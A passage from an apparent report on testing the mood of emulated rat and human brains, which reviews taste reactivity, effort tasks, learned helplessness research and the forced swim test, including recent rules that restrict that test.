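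3. A scorer goes through the video in slow motion. Rhythmic tongue protrusions, sideways tongue protrusions and paw licking count as positive. Gapes, chin rubbing, face washing and flailing forelimbs count as negative. Ordinary mouth movements are neutral.
4. The scorer adds up each category. A sideways protrusion or a gape counts as one. Rhythmic protrusions count as one for every two seconds and paw licking as one for every five, so that long bouts don't swamp the total.

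If a rat sticks its tongue out sideways three times, sticks it out rhythmically for eight seconds and licks its paws for ten seconds, its positive score is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

The test can also distinguish avoidance from dislike. Grill describes an experiment in which rats learned to associate a new sugar taste with nausea, with gut discomfort from lactose, or with foot shock. All three groups later cut their intake of the sugar about equally, but only the nausea group gaped at it.

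### What dopamine and opioids change

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produces pleasure, and Berridge and Robinson believed it too, according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. If the theory were right, a rat without dopamine should react less positively to sugar. *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) reported essentially normal reactions in rats that had stopped eating after a toxin destroyed many of their dopamine neurons. But the rats had lost only about 85 percent of their dopamine on average, and the rest might have been enough for pleasure.

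Berridge and Robinson therefore aimed for greater dopamine losses. They gave the toxin to 28 rats and a harmless solution to 10, tube-fed the rats that stopped eating, and analyzed the 12 that ate nothing voluntarily throughout the tests. These 12 had lost an average of 90 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 percent in the nucleus accumbens, two regions involved in movement and motivation. Three had lost over 99 percent in both regions.

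All 12 dopamine-depleted rats would have starved with food in front of them. Yet their positive reactions to sucrose did not differ significantly from those of the controls, and like the controls, they reacted more to a stronger solution. With so few rats, the experiment could have missed a small loss of liking. But the eight that had lost over 98 percent of their neostriatal dopamine made more positive reactions than the controls (5.9 against 3.3), whereas a loss of pleasure should have led to fewer. The three most depleted rats did not show this increase.

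Raising dopamine, by contrast, increases wanting. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine pathways among others, makes rats eat avidly. But Berridge and Robinson report that it does not make the rats' reactions to sweet tastes more positive and, if anything, makes them more negative. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, has a more specific effect. When researchers injected it into the nucleus accumbens, cues for sucrose triggered more pursuit, but the rats' reactions to the taste did not increase.

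Opioids can amplify liking at small sites called hedonic hotspots. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected an opioid drug into the front inner part of the olfactory tubercle, a region at the base of the forebrain. The rats' positive reactions to weak sucrose rose to 173 percent of their level after a drug-free injection. The same drug injected into the outer part lowered them to 61 percent. The drug caused no such reactions before the rats tasted the sugar, so it wasn't just making the tongue move. The groups had 13 and 12 rats, and the study tested only one dose.

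A test for low mood also has to detect a fall in liking. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports such a fall in rats with damage to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. The rats made fewer tongue protrusions to sucrose at every concentration, but their negative reactions stayed normal.

Some evidence does link dopamine to liking. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that drugs that block dopamine shorten a rat's bursts of licking, just as diluting the sugar does. This suggests that the drugs blunt pleasure. Berridge and Robinson argue that a rat has to want the sugar to start each new bout, so licking measures both wanting and liking.

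*Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* reports that sucrose in the mouth released less dopamine in the nucleus accumbens after rats had learned to associate it with nausea. Dopamine can therefore track whether a taste is good, even if rats can like the taste without dopamine. An operator who measured only dopamine in an emulation could mistake a change in wanting for a change in liking, or the reverse.

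### Automated scoring of mouse faces

Scoring videos by hand is slow, and taste reactivity measures only responses to tastes. In *Facial expressions of emotion states and their neuronal correlates in mice* (2020), Dolensek, Gehrlach and colleagues filmed mice whose heads were held still. The mice tasted sucrose or bitter quinine, received tail shocks or an injection that caused nausea, or spontaneously froze or tried to escape. People could see that a mouse's face had moved but could not easily tell why.

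The team converted each video frame into a list of numbers describing the edges in the image and their directions, then trained a program to identify the event. The program was right 99 percent of the time for sweet and bitter tastes, 96 percent for shock and 92 percent for freezing. Random guessing among the seven categories, one of which was a neutral face, would be right about 14 percent of the time.

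The program's labels are partly assumptions, since the team defined "pleasure" as the average face of a mouse tasting sucrose. But the faces did not depend only on the taste. Thirsty mice looked more "pleased" by the same sucrose than mice that weren't thirsty. Mice that had learned to associate sucrose with nausea responded to it with the "disgust" face.

Later work has extended the method. *Cracking the Valence Code* (2025) recorded mice running on a floating ball and arranged their facial expressions by valence and arousal. *A New Tool for Quantifying Mouse Facial Expressions* (2023) measured individual features and found that some change the same way for good and bad events, so a tester should not rely on ear position or any other single feature.

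Dolensek and colleagues triggered facial expressions in mice with two-second stimuli, and about 60 percent of the expressions lasted under five seconds, so an expression is evidence of a brief emotion. To look for a lasting mood, an operator would need to give an emulated mouse the same sucrose over several emulated weeks and see whether its "pleasure" face weakened. A virtual camera can follow the mouse's head, so the operator wouldn't need to hold it still.

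### Progressive ratio schedules

A progressive ratio schedule measures how much work an animal will do for a reward. The name goes back to a 1961 paper by Hodos. The usual procedure is:

1. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for a sugar pellet.
2. In the test, each pellet costs more presses than the last. On one common schedule, pellet number n costs 5e^(0.2n) − 5 presses, rounded to a whole number. The first twelve pellets cost 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25, 32, 40 and 50 presses.
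3. The session ends when the rat has gone a set time, such as 20 minutes, without earning a pellet.
4. The last requirement the rat completed is its breakpoint.

A rat with a breakpoint of 50 has pressed 216 times for 12 pellets, while a rat with a breakpoint of 12 has pressed 34 times for six.

It is less clear that the breakpoint falls with mood. Markov cites a 1998 paper by Barr and Phillips, who found that chronic mild stress had no effect on how hard rats worked for sucrose. Perhaps stress reduces sucrose drinking without reducing wanting, or perhaps one of the tests measures something else. Either way, a normal breakpoint is not strong evidence that a rat is well.

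### Choosing between effort and ease

John Salamone and his colleagues developed tasks in which a rat can avoid the work and still eat. In one, the rat enters a T-shaped maze with a larger reward in one arm and a smaller one in the other:

1. The rat explores both arms until it reliably goes to the larger reward, for example four pellets instead of two.
2. The experimenter puts a barrier in front of the larger reward and counts how often the rat climbs it.
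3. The experimenter removes the barrier to check that the rat still prefers four pellets.
4. The experimenter replaces the barrier and empties the other arm, to check that the rat can climb when it has no easier option.

In another version of the effort task, the rat can press a lever for a food it prefers or eat ordinary chow without pressing. *Putting desire on a budget* summarizes Salamone's findings that changing dopamine did not alter which food rats preferred when neither took effort to get, but that more dopamine increased the effort they would make for the preferred one. There is also a human version of the effort task.

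Suppose each pellet is worth w to the rat and the effort of climbing subtracts c. The rat should climb when 4w − c > 2w, or 2w > c. If w is 1 and c is 1.5, it climbs. It stops climbing if w falls to 0.7, but also if w stays at 1 and c rises to 2.2. The rat's choices in this task alone therefore don't show whether it wants food less or finds climbing harder.

Replacing the barrier with a wait can help tell the two rats apart. If an ordinary rat dislikes the wait as much as it disliked the barrier, the wait also subtracts 1.5 from the value of the four pellets. The rat with the lower w still takes the two pellets, because the two extra pellets it would get by waiting are worth only 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to it. The rat that only found climbing harder now waits for the four. This assumes that low mood doesn't make waiting itself more unpleasant.

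### One emulated rat

Suppose an operator tests an emulated rat repeatedly under good conditions, then tests it again after it has spent a month in a different virtual cage. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Usual range | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reactions to sucrose | 14 to 26 | 19 |
| Negative reactions to quinine | 16 to 28 | 21 |
| Free pellets eaten in ten minutes | 30 to 50 | 41 |
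| Breakpoint | 32 to 77 | 12 |
| Chooses larger reward, with barrier | 70 to 95% | 30% |
| Chooses larger reward, without barrier | 90 to 100% | 95% |
| Presses per second while pressing | 2.4 to 3.2 | 2.9 |

The rat reacts normally to sucrose, so its liking is probably intact. It eats free pellets as usual, so it isn't full. It still knows where the larger reward is and prefers it when there is no barrier. It also presses at its normal speed. But it will make less effort for food, and the best explanation is reduced wanting. An operator who had checked only its reactions to sucrose would have missed this.

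Changing a single result can point to a different explanation.

| Changed result | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reactions to sucrose fall to 6 | Less liking, which may also explain the low breakpoint | Whether its taste neurons still respond to sucrose |
| It eats only 10 free pellets | Fullness or illness | Hunger signals, then the breakpoint when it is hungrier |
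| It chooses the larger reward half the time without a barrier | It has forgotten the maze or no longer tells the rewards apart | Its choices after more training |
| It presses once per second | Fatigue or a motor fault | The breakpoint with a lighter lever |

In the first row, the emulation reacts normally to quinine, so a faulty mouth model is unlikely. If it reacted weakly to both sucrose and quinine, a fault in taste or in the mouth model would be the first thing to suspect.

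### Pleasure or reflex

Positive reactions to sugar don't require a whole brain. Grill and Norgren found that decerebrate rats, in which they had disconnected the forebrain from the lower brainstem, reacted to tastes much as intact rats did. A skeptic could conclude that the tongue's response to sugar is a reflex, like the knee jerk.

Berridge and Robinson reply that a simple reflex should give the same response to the same taste. Intact rats start to gape at sucrose once they associate it with nausea, but decerebrate rats don't. The rats without dopamine did learn to gape at a sweet solution, so their forebrains were still influencing their reactions. Berridge and Robinson also argue that learning doesn't make the sugar taste bitter, since people who have developed such an aversion say the food tastes as sweet as before, but unpleasant.

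This is good evidence that an intact rat's reactions reflect how its forebrain evaluates a taste, but those reactions can't show whether the rat feels pleasure.

The decerebrate rats suggest that an emulation with a working lower brainstem might pass the test with no forebrain at all. Grill also describes rats that had lost everything above and in front of the thalamus and rejected every taste, including sugar. An emulation missing the same parts might reject sugar from its first run, and its operator could mistake the effect of the missing parts for severe anhedonia.

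To check whether the forebrain is involved, the operator can pair a mildly bitter taste with something the emulation likes. In living rats, such pairing can turn negative reactions to a taste into positive ones. If the emulation's reactions also improve, they are not a fixed reflex. This test also avoids making the emulation feel sick.

### Low mood, fatigue or a motor fault

Dopamine affects movement as well as motivation, so low effort is especially hard to interpret when the dopamine system has changed. *Elevated dopamine alters consummatory pattern generation and increases behavioral variability during learning* found that mice with chronically high dopamine ran about more than ordinary mice but licked more slowly within a bout, at 7.66 licks per second instead of 8.28. *Putting desire on a budget* treats dopamine as a regulator of how freely an animal uses energy. On that view, a rat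 that stops pressing a lever for food early may be saving energy, even if it wants the food as much as before.

An operator can test some of these explanations in ways impossible with a living rat. In one restored run, the operator holds the muscles at their rested level throughout the session. If the breakpoint returns to normal, muscle fatigue was the cause. In another, the lever needs almost no force. A weak rat should then press much more, while a rat with little interest in sugar should show a smaller increase, because each pellet still takes time and repeated presses. If neither change raises the breakpoint, reduced wanting becomes more likely, but so does a fault in the model's dopamine system.

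Fatigue doesn't always rule out low mood, because depressed people often feel tired without exerting themselves. Tiredness that persists when the simulated muscles are fully rested could be part of the low mood.

### The face, mouth and energy model

To show taste reactivity, an emulated rat needs a sense of taste, a jaw, a tongue, the ability to swallow, forelimbs that can reach its mouth, and the brainstem circuits that coordinate them. As with ultrasonic calls, reading the brain's commands to the muscles may be enough, at least to distinguish a gape from a tongue protrusion. Paw licking would be harder to identify this way because it depends on where the paws are.

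Facial scoring needs a simulated face with movable ears, whiskers, nose, cheeks and eyelids. *Beyond the three-chamber test* notes that rodents have weakly developed facial muscles and change their expressions relatively little. Small errors in the model could therefore hide a reaction. A program trained on videos of living mice may also fail on a rendered face. The operator would need to retrain it on the emulation's reactions to known tastes, or match the simulated face closely to real video.

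The effort tests need a body that gets hungry, with a stomach that fills, energy stores that run down and recover, and muscles that tire and recover. If nothing tires or fills the rat, it may keep pressing the lever whatever its mood. If its muscles tire but never recover, its breakpoint will keep falling even when it is doing well.

At one-hundredth of real speed, a one-minute taste trial takes an hour and 40 minutes, while an hour of lever pressing takes just over four days, so it makes sense to test taste reactions first. If the emulation doesn't react to sugar at all, the operator should look for the reason before spending four days measuring a breakpoint.

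## Learned helplessness and the forced swim test

An animal in a low mood may stop working for good things and may also stop trying to end bad ones. In learned helplessness, an animal that was earlier exposed to a threat it could not control fails to escape one that it could. Many researchers have treated this passivity as a sign of despair, and have interpreted the floating of rodents in the forced swim test the same way. Two of the psychologists who discovered learned helplessness have since reversed their explanation of it, and several governments now restrict the swim test.

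### The three-group experiment

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) traces research on learned helplessness to the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier gave dogs 64 trials in which a tone accompanied a foot shock. They later put the dogs in a shuttlebox, a two-sided chamber where jumping over a low barrier ends the shock. Untreated dogs learned this easily, but most of the treated dogs never did. Overmier and Martin Seligman then left out the tone and got the same result, so the shocks alone were enough to cause the failure.

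The shocks might have harmed the dogs directly, or the dogs might have failed because nothing they did had made any difference. In 1967 Seligman and Steven Maier separated these possibilities with three groups:

1. Dogs in the "escapable" group could end each shock by pressing a panel.
2. Each dog in the "yoked" group had a partner in the escapable group. Its shocks started and stopped at the same moments as its partner's, whatever it did.
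3. Dogs in the third group received no shocks.

In the shuttlebox, dogs that had controlled their shocks learned to escape just as well as dogs that had received no shocks. The yoked dogs failed to learn, although they had received the same shocks as their partners.

Control has an exact meaning here. An animal controls an outcome if its action changes the outcome's probability:

control = P(shock ends | action) − P(shock ends | no action)

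Suppose a shock ends in 90 percent of the seconds in which a dog presses the panel and never ends otherwise. The dog's control is 0.9. For its yoked partner, the shock might end in 20 percent of seconds whether it presses or not, so its control is 0. If the yoked dog presses a third of the time, about a third of its shocks will end during a press. An animal that learned only from the times when a press coincided with the shock ending might keep pressing. To learn that pressing is useless, it also has to track how often the shock ends when it isn't pressing.

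According to the dominant theory of the time, animals learned only from coincidences of this kind. Maier and Seligman argued that the yoked dogs had learned that their actions made no difference and expected the same in the shuttlebox. In their account, the dogs tried less because they expected no relief, and when they did jump, their earlier experience made it harder to learn that jumping worked.

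This explanation did not account for some of the facts. The passivity lasted only two or three days, which is surprisingly short if it came from something the animal had learned. Inescapable shock also disrupted sleep, increased fear, and reduced aggression and social contact. A belief that escape is impossible would not obviously cause any of these effects.

### Why Maier and Seligman reversed their account

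In 2016 Maier and Seligman revised the theory to fit later findings about the brain. In the new version, passivity is the unlearned, default response to prolonged threat, and an animal can learn that it has control.

Most of the evidence comes from male rats. One rat sits in a small box with electrodes attached to its tail, which extends out the back of the box. The rat can end each shock by turning a wheel with its front paws. A second rat receives the same shocks, but its wheel does nothing. A third sits in the apparatus and receives no shocks.

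Prolonged shock excites the dorsal raphe nucleus, a group of cells in the brainstem that sends serotonin to much of the brain. The serotonin increases fear by acting on one region and inhibits escape by acting on another. The cells become far more active in yoked rats than in rats that can control the shock. Yoked rats did not become passive when experimenters destroyed the nucleus, or when they inhibited its serotonin neurons during either the shocks or the later test. Activating those neurons with a drug made rats passive without any shock.

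The neurons also stay oversensitive for a few days because the receptors that normally restrain them stop responding properly. During that time, even five minutes with a young rat can trigger a large release of serotonin. This explains why helplessness is brief and affects so many kinds of behavior.

The raphe cannot easily detect whether the rat has control. In rats it has only about 30,000 neurons, and it lacks the sensory and motor input needed to compare wheel turns with the ends of shocks. The excitatory signals it receives during shock are equally strong with and without control. The difference in its serotonin neurons' activity comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline. When a rat has control, neurons there activate inhibitory cells in the raphe, which quiet the serotonin neurons.

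*Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* describes the most direct test, in which experimenters used the drug muscimol to silence the prefrontal cortex during the shocks while measuring serotonin in the raphe. Rats with a working wheel learned to turn it as quickly as usual, but their raphe responded as if they had no control, and they later failed to escape in the shuttlebox. Silencing made no difference to yoked rats or to rats that received no shocks.

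The team then did the reverse, using a drug to activate the prefrontal cortex while yoked rats received inescapable shocks. These rats later escaped normally, even though they had never controlled the shocks. Control therefore seems to protect rats only because it activates this circuit.

Earlier control can also protect a rat against later threats, an effect Seligman and Maier called immunization. Rats that had control over shocks were less affected a week later by inescapable shock, or by defeat in a fight with another rat. The experimenters staged the fights on a different floor with different staff, so familiar surroundings cannot explain the protection. In another experiment, rats that had control over shocks at 35 days of age were still protected 56 days later. Blocking protein synthesis in the prefrontal cortex after the controllable shocks prevented this long-term protection but left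 the immediate benefit of control intact.

Whether control protects a rat also depends on how the rat learns to turn the wheel. A goal-directed learning system tracks whether an action causes an outcome, while a habit system repeats an action in familiar surroundings whether or not it still causes anything. Control protected male rats only if the goal-directed system was working. Female rats turned the wheel just as well, but they relied mainly on the habit system and gained no protection. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex shifted them to goal-directed learning, and control then protected them.

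This is strong evidence about a circuit in rats, because the experimenters changed the circuit in both directions and got the predicted results. However, Baratta and colleagues are reviewing largely their own work, and it is less clear how much of it applies to other species or other kinds of stress. *Animal models of major depression* notes that some rodents do not become helpless even after inescapable shock. *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*, an imaging study of healthy adults, links the same general region to expecting control.

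Being able to end a shock does not protect rats from all of its effects. Shocked rats drank less sucrose relative to water and ran less on their exercise wheels whether or not they could end the shock, and stress hormones rose by the same amount in both groups. An emulated rat could therefore pass a helplessness test and still have lost interest in sugar.

### How a modeling fault can look like helplessness

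An emulation with a weak prefrontal model might become passive after any prolonged stress, even stress it had controlled throughout. Suppose an emulated male rat spends a week turning off a loud noise by pressing a lever, which works every time. If the rat then doesn't try to escape from a bright light, its history doesn't explain why it gave up. Its prefrontal model may have been too weak to restrain the raphe, even though the rat learned to press the lever.

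A weak prefrontal model alone should not make an emulated rat passive, since silencing the region had no effect on unshocked rats. But the experimenters silenced it only during the first phase. A fault in an emulation would also be present during the escape test, which may itself be stressful enough to trigger passivity, the default response.

An overactive raphe model would be a more serious fault, because it could make an emulation passive without any stress. Conversely, if the modelers leave out serotonin's slow effects, the emulation may never become helpless.

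The three-group design can help tell these cases apart. The numbers below are invented and show how many of 20 escape trials an emulated rat fails.

| After control | After no control | After no stressor | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 2 | The usual pattern in male rats |
| 14 | 14 | 2 | A weak prefrontal model, or a normal female rat |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | A stressor that was too mild, a resilient animal, or a missing serotonin effect |
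| 14 | 14 | 14 | A motor or sensory fault, an overactive raphe, or a low mood that was already present |

An operator who tested the emulation only after an uncontrollable stressor would see 14 failures in three of the four rows and could not tell those three cases apart. The operator also needs to know the sex of the scanned rat, as the second row shows. Someone who compared a female's results with the older literature on males could spend months looking for a nonexistent fault.

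The operator can use food as a gentler way to check part of the prefrontal circuit. The emulated rat first learns to press a lever that delivers a pellet in 20 percent of the seconds in which the rat presses it. Seconds without a press deliver nothing. The operator then starts delivering free pellets in 20 percent of the seconds without a press, which reduces the rat's control over the food from 0.2 to 0. A rat using goal-directed learning should press less, while one relying on habit should keep pressing for longer. The sessions need to be short because free food also fills the rat up. Passing this check would show that the emulation can detect control, but the operator would still have to confirm that the signal reaches the raphe.

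### The forced swim test

Roger Porsolt and his colleagues introduced the forced swim test in 1977 to screen possible antidepressants. Animal Research Review Panel's *The forced swim test in rats and mice* (2022), a guideline for ethics committees in New South Wales, Australia, describes the original procedure for rats:

1. The experimenter puts the rat in a cylinder of water at 25°C, with no way out.
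2. The rat swims, climbs at the walls and sometimes dives, then spends more and more time floating.
3. After 15 minutes the experimenter takes the rat out, dries it and returns it to its cage.
4. The next day the rat goes back into the water for five or six minutes, and the experimenter measures how soon or how long it floats.

A common modification for rats uses water 30 cm deep instead of 15 to 18 cm, so that they can't steady themselves by touching the bottom with their tails. Observers record whether the rat is mainly swimming, climbing or floating in each five-second interval. Mice usually get a single six-minute session, and only the last four minutes count. A mouse that floats for 150 of those 240 seconds is immobile 62.5 percent of the time.

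Water temperature and strain can change the results considerably. Rats float less in water at 20°C than at 25 or 30°C, while mice float less in warmer water. *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023), from the UK's Animals in Science Committee, found that project licences gave water temperatures from 16 to 30°C, with little explanation of the choice. In a comparison of 11 mouse strains, the strain that floated longest did so, on average, for more than ten times as long as the strain that floated least.

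An emulated rat would add further sources of error. If its simulated body is too buoyant, it can float without effort and may stop swimming early. If its muscles never tire and its body never cools, it may have less reason to stop. An operator could easily mistake either error for a difference in mood.

### Immobility as despair

Porsolt's group called floating "behavioral despair", and many researchers have used similar language since. PETA's *The invalidity of the forced swim test* (2026) cites an estimate by Marc Molendijk and Ron de Kloet that about 2,020 of the 4,300 papers then published on the test called floating "depression-like". PETA, an animal rights organization, campaigns against the test, but much of its report summarizes published experiments that others can check.

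The main evidence that floating in the forced swim test reflects despair is that antidepressants make rodents swim for longer. Floating is also linked to stress hormones and to waking inactivity in mice, which suggests that a lasting state can influence this behavior.

The drug evidence is weaker than it looks. A single day of treatment is enough to reduce floating, but most antidepressants take weeks to relieve depression in people, so the drugs may change swimming through a different mechanism. A drug that relieves low mood in people could also make a healthy rat swim longer even if the rat was not in a low mood.

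The forced swim test also differs from learned helplessness in whether the animal can escape. A rat that stays still in a shuttlebox is making a mistake, because a jump would end the shock, but a rat that stops struggling in the cylinder has correctly judged that it can't get out.

In an experiment that PETA describes, K. A. O'Neill and D. Valentino tested whether floating is learned helplessness by letting some rats escape from the water during their first swim. If it were, these rats should have floated less in their second swim than rats that had found no way out, but they didn't. Helplessness also carries over to new situations, yet an earlier swim had no effect on how rats behaved in other stressful procedures, such as inescapable shock.

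### Immobility as learned energy saving

Alternatively, a rat may float to save energy because it has learned that struggling is useless. De Pablo and colleagues found that rats given anisomycin, a drug that disrupts memory formation, floated less on the second day than untreated rats. The drug made no difference on the first day. Floating on the second day therefore depends partly on remembering the first.

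This result alone does not rule out despair, because helplessness could also depend on memory. It is more convincing alongside O'Neill and Valentino's finding that the chance to escape made no difference. The rats may have remembered that they could survive the water, or that someone would eventually take them out.

Nishimura and colleagues looked at whether floating helps a rat survive. They left rats in the water until they sank, which took up to two hours. Rats that had floated more in the first 15 minutes stayed up longer. Rats that struggled more also defecated more, a possible sign of greater fear. If so, the struggling rats may have been in a worse state than the floating ones. But the experimenters did not control how much each rat floated, so the floaters may have stayed up longer simply because they were calmer or more buoyant.

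Floating could be useful and still depend on mood. Suppose a rat keeps trying to escape as long as it puts the chance that the next attempt will succeed above 1 in 10, and that it estimates this chance as

1 ÷ (failed attempts + 2).

In an example with invented numbers, the subject's estimated chance of success starts at 1 in 2 and falls to 1 in 10 after eight failures, so it stops trying. Several changes would make it stop sooner.

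| Rat | What differs | Failed attempts before it floats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Starts at 1 in 2 | 8 |
| Gloomy | Starts at 1 in 5 | 5 |
| Remembers yesterday | Counts four of yesterday's failures | 4 |
| Weak | Needs a chance above 1 in 5 to justify the effort | 3 |

The gloomy rat floats early because it expects less, just as a pessimistic rat does in a judgment bias test. But a good memory or weak muscles make a rat float even earlier, so although mood affects floating, floating can be a poor measure of mood.

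### A drug screen that needs no mood

The test could also be useful for finding antidepressants even if floating has nothing to do with despair. A screening test only has to give positive results for drugs that work in people and negative results for those that don't. The Animals in Science Committee reports that, in published studies, every class of licensed antidepressant has reduced immobility. Anti-anxiety drugs with no antidepressant effect do not reduce it.

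The record is less consistent for particular drugs and species. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, the most familiar modern antidepressants, usually had no effect in the original rat version, although the modified version detects them more reliably. NC3Rs' *Forced swim test* (2024), a position paper from the UK's national center for replacing and reducing animal research, accepts that the test has predicted the effects of current drugs that act through serotonin and norepinephrine. It also lists known false positives. It is still uncertain whether the test would detect drugs that work in new ways. Stimulants and sedatives are a problem because they can change how much an animal moves without affecting depression.

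Emily Trunnell, a neuroscientist at PETA, and Constança Carvalho examined 109 compounds that large drug companies had tested with the forced swim test. Only 28 percent were later studied for depression in people. The test appeared to have correctly predicted a benefit for three, and none of the 109 is now an approved treatment for depression.

These figures are weaker evidence against the test than they first appear. Almost 80 of the compounds had no human results, so we can't tell whether the test was right about them. The Animals in Science Committee also notes that companies abandon drugs for many reasons. Still, three apparent successes are little support for a test the industry used for decades.

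Published results probably exaggerate the test's accuracy as well. A 2025 review by Martins and colleagues, which PETA summarizes, found strong signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. Only 1 percent of the studies reported a sample size calculation, random assignment or blinding.

In *Mapping the evolution of the forced swim test*, the largest review of the rat literature, Brandwein, Leenaars and colleagues (2026) covered 3,907 papers published from 1977 to the end of 2021 and built a database of procedures and drugs so that others can avoid repeating experiments. They conclude that the field is still divided over whether rats' behaviour in the test reflects despair or adaptive coping and learning. They think the test could be part of a larger set of tests for depression until researchers have valid alternatives.

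The evidence for learning and coping is stronger than the evidence for despair, mainly because letting rats escape did not change what they did later. The test's success as a drug screen is compatible with both explanations, and it doesn't help determine an emulation's mood, because a screen can work well without measuring mood.

### Rules and funding in 2026

Regulators have mostly drawn the same distinction between modeling depression and screening drugs. The Animals in Science Committee reviewed 18 British project licences and recommended in 2023 that the Home Office reject proposals to use the test as a model of depression or to study anxiety. It thought drug screening and research on stress biology might still justify the test if applicants explained why they needed it.

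In *Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom* (2024), Sharpe, the responsible minister, accepted every recommendation and said he aimed to eliminate the test. According to a Home Office answer in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments*, the number of licences that allowed it fell from nine in March 2024 to four. By November 2025 three were left, all due to end by 2028. The UK government's *Replacing animals in science strategy* (2025), in a passage that PETA quotes, says the regulator's default position should be that the test's benefits do not justify its harms. The strategy dates from Keir Starmer's government, and Vet Times' *Animal testing action demanded as report reveals species increases* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham was to replace him on July 20, 2026. The remaining licences should still end on schedule, but decisions about new ones will depend on current policy.

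Ireland followed in February 2026, when a national committee report led it to ban using the test to model depression or study anxiety disorders. Experimenters there may no longer make animals swim to exhaustion.

In Australia, the Animal Research Review Panel advised ethics committees in 2022 to refuse the test as a model of depression and to allow drug screening only in exceptional cases. New South Wales made the test illegal in 2024. The country's main medical research funder, NHMRC (2023), does not allow new projects it funds to use the test to study depression-like behavior or anxiety. Any other use requires robust evidence that the test is valid for that purpose and a compelling reason why no alternative would do. Researchers with existing grants had three months to justify continuing.

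Many institutions have gone further than the law requires. PETA lists more than 40 universities and institutes that have told it or its partners that they no longer use the forced swim test or would not permit it, including King's College London and the universities of Bristol, Melbourne and Adelaide. Nineteen companies have made similar commitments, including Pfizer, Roche and AstraZeneca. We can't tell from these statements why an institution stopped, and public pressure probably contributed. The US Food and Drug Administration does not require results from the test, and according to PETA, neither does any other national or international regulator.

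These decisions also rest on the harm to the animals, so a ban alone would not prove that the test is invalid. But organizations that disagree about using the test to screen drugs nearly all reject floating as a measure of depression, and an emulation's operator would have no better reason to accept it.

### Proposed replacements

The Animals in Science Committee found no reliable, accepted non-animal method that could replace the forced swim test for the uses it considered justifiable. Researchers are working on human brain cells grown from stem cells, biological markers of depression, and computer analysis of patient data. These might help find drugs, but none would show an operator whether a particular emulated rat is in a low mood.

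Other animal tests are closer to what an operator needs. In the sinking platform test, a mouse first learns to climb out of the water onto a platform. The platforms then sink under it, and the experimenter measures how long the mouse keeps looking for another. Giving up is easier to interpret here than in the forced swim test, where the cylinder has no exit, because the mouse has learned that escape is possible. But the mouse can also stop because it has learned that platforms no longer work, or because it is tired.

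The tail suspension test is no better for this purpose, because the mouse again cannot escape. Licence holders told the Animals in Science Committee that they would prefer measures such as grooming, nest building, interest in new objects and sucrose preference where these could answer the question. They also mentioned water mazes shallow enough for the animal to paddle through.

An operator could use the idea of the sinking platform without the water. An emulated rat learns that any of six levers delivers food, and then each lever stops working after one press. The operator counts how many levers the rat tries before it gives up. This measures persistence after failure, and the worst outcome for the rat is missed food. Nobody has established that low mood changes the result, and the rat's hunger and memory would also affect it.

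### What passivity in an emulation would show

An operator is most likely to come across passivity by chance, when an emulated rat stops reacting to things it used to avoid. The first thing to check is whether the rat's actions have been having no effect, as was the case for the fish in open loop.

If the simulated surroundings work, a yoked comparison can show whether lack of control causes helplessness. The operator restores the same snapshot of the emulated rat twice. In one run, the rat can turn a wheel to switch off a bright light, which rats dislike. In the other, the light follows the timing recorded in the first run, whatever the rat does. Differences in temperament could explain the result with two living rats, but not here, because both runs start with the same animal. The operator needs several pairs of runs with different random seeds, and a third set of runs without the light.

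A light is much milder than the shocks in the published experiments, so it may not activate the raphe enough to make the rat passive. If the rat behaves the same after both runs, that is therefore only weak evidence that the emulation can't become helpless. If the rat is passive only after the uncontrollable light, the result is hard to explain by a general fault in its movement or senses.

The operator should also check how earlier experience of control affects the emulation, by letting it control the light before exposing it to the uncontrollable version. If this prevents the passivity, the prefrontal circuit can probably both detect control and store the effect. A normal emulation may already have this protection. For example, a rat that learned to avoid puffs of air in a judgment bias task has spent weeks controlling something unpleasant, so it might stay active in a helplessness test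 even if its mood were low.

The motor check should use the same movement for a different purpose. If the rat won't cross a barrier to get away from the light, the operator can put food on the other side. A rat that crosses at once for food has working legs and can see the barrier. If it doesn't cross for food either, it may be weak, full or uninterested in food, and the checks used in the effort tests can help the operator tell which.

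Suppose an emulated male rat is passive only after uncontrollable events, earlier experience of control prevents this passivity, and the rat moves normally for food. This would be good evidence that lack of control has put it in a state that carries over to new situations. In living rats, that state lasts two or three days and includes increased fear, so it may be closer to anxiety than to depression. If the emulation is still passive after two emulated weeks, a single uncontrollable event is unlikely to be the cause, and the operator should look for an ongoing one.

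## Testing emulated humans

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, but an emulated person, unlike a rat, might be able to describe their own mood. The operator could ask about it first, then compare the answers with the emulation's results on behavioral tasks that psychologists use with living people. Psychologists adapted some of these tasks from the rodent tests.

### What questionnaires measure

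On the PHQ-8, a common depression questionnaire, people rate how often they have had each of eight problems in the past two weeks, from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. Researchers sometimes measure anhedonia by adding up four items from the longer Beck Depression Inventory, which cover loss of pleasure, interest, energy and sex drive. Other questionnaires cover only anhedonia, with questions such as whether the person would enjoy a favorite meal.

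A disturbed sense of the body could distort PHQ-8 scores, because four of the eight items concern sleep, energy, appetite, and slowed or restless movement. If an emulation's builders left out hunger and sleep, the emulated person could score 3 on all four items and reach 12 while in a good mood. The operator should therefore look at the separate items as well as the total. The questionnaire also asks about the past two weeks, so someone who has been running for three emulated days has to answer mostly about life before the scan.

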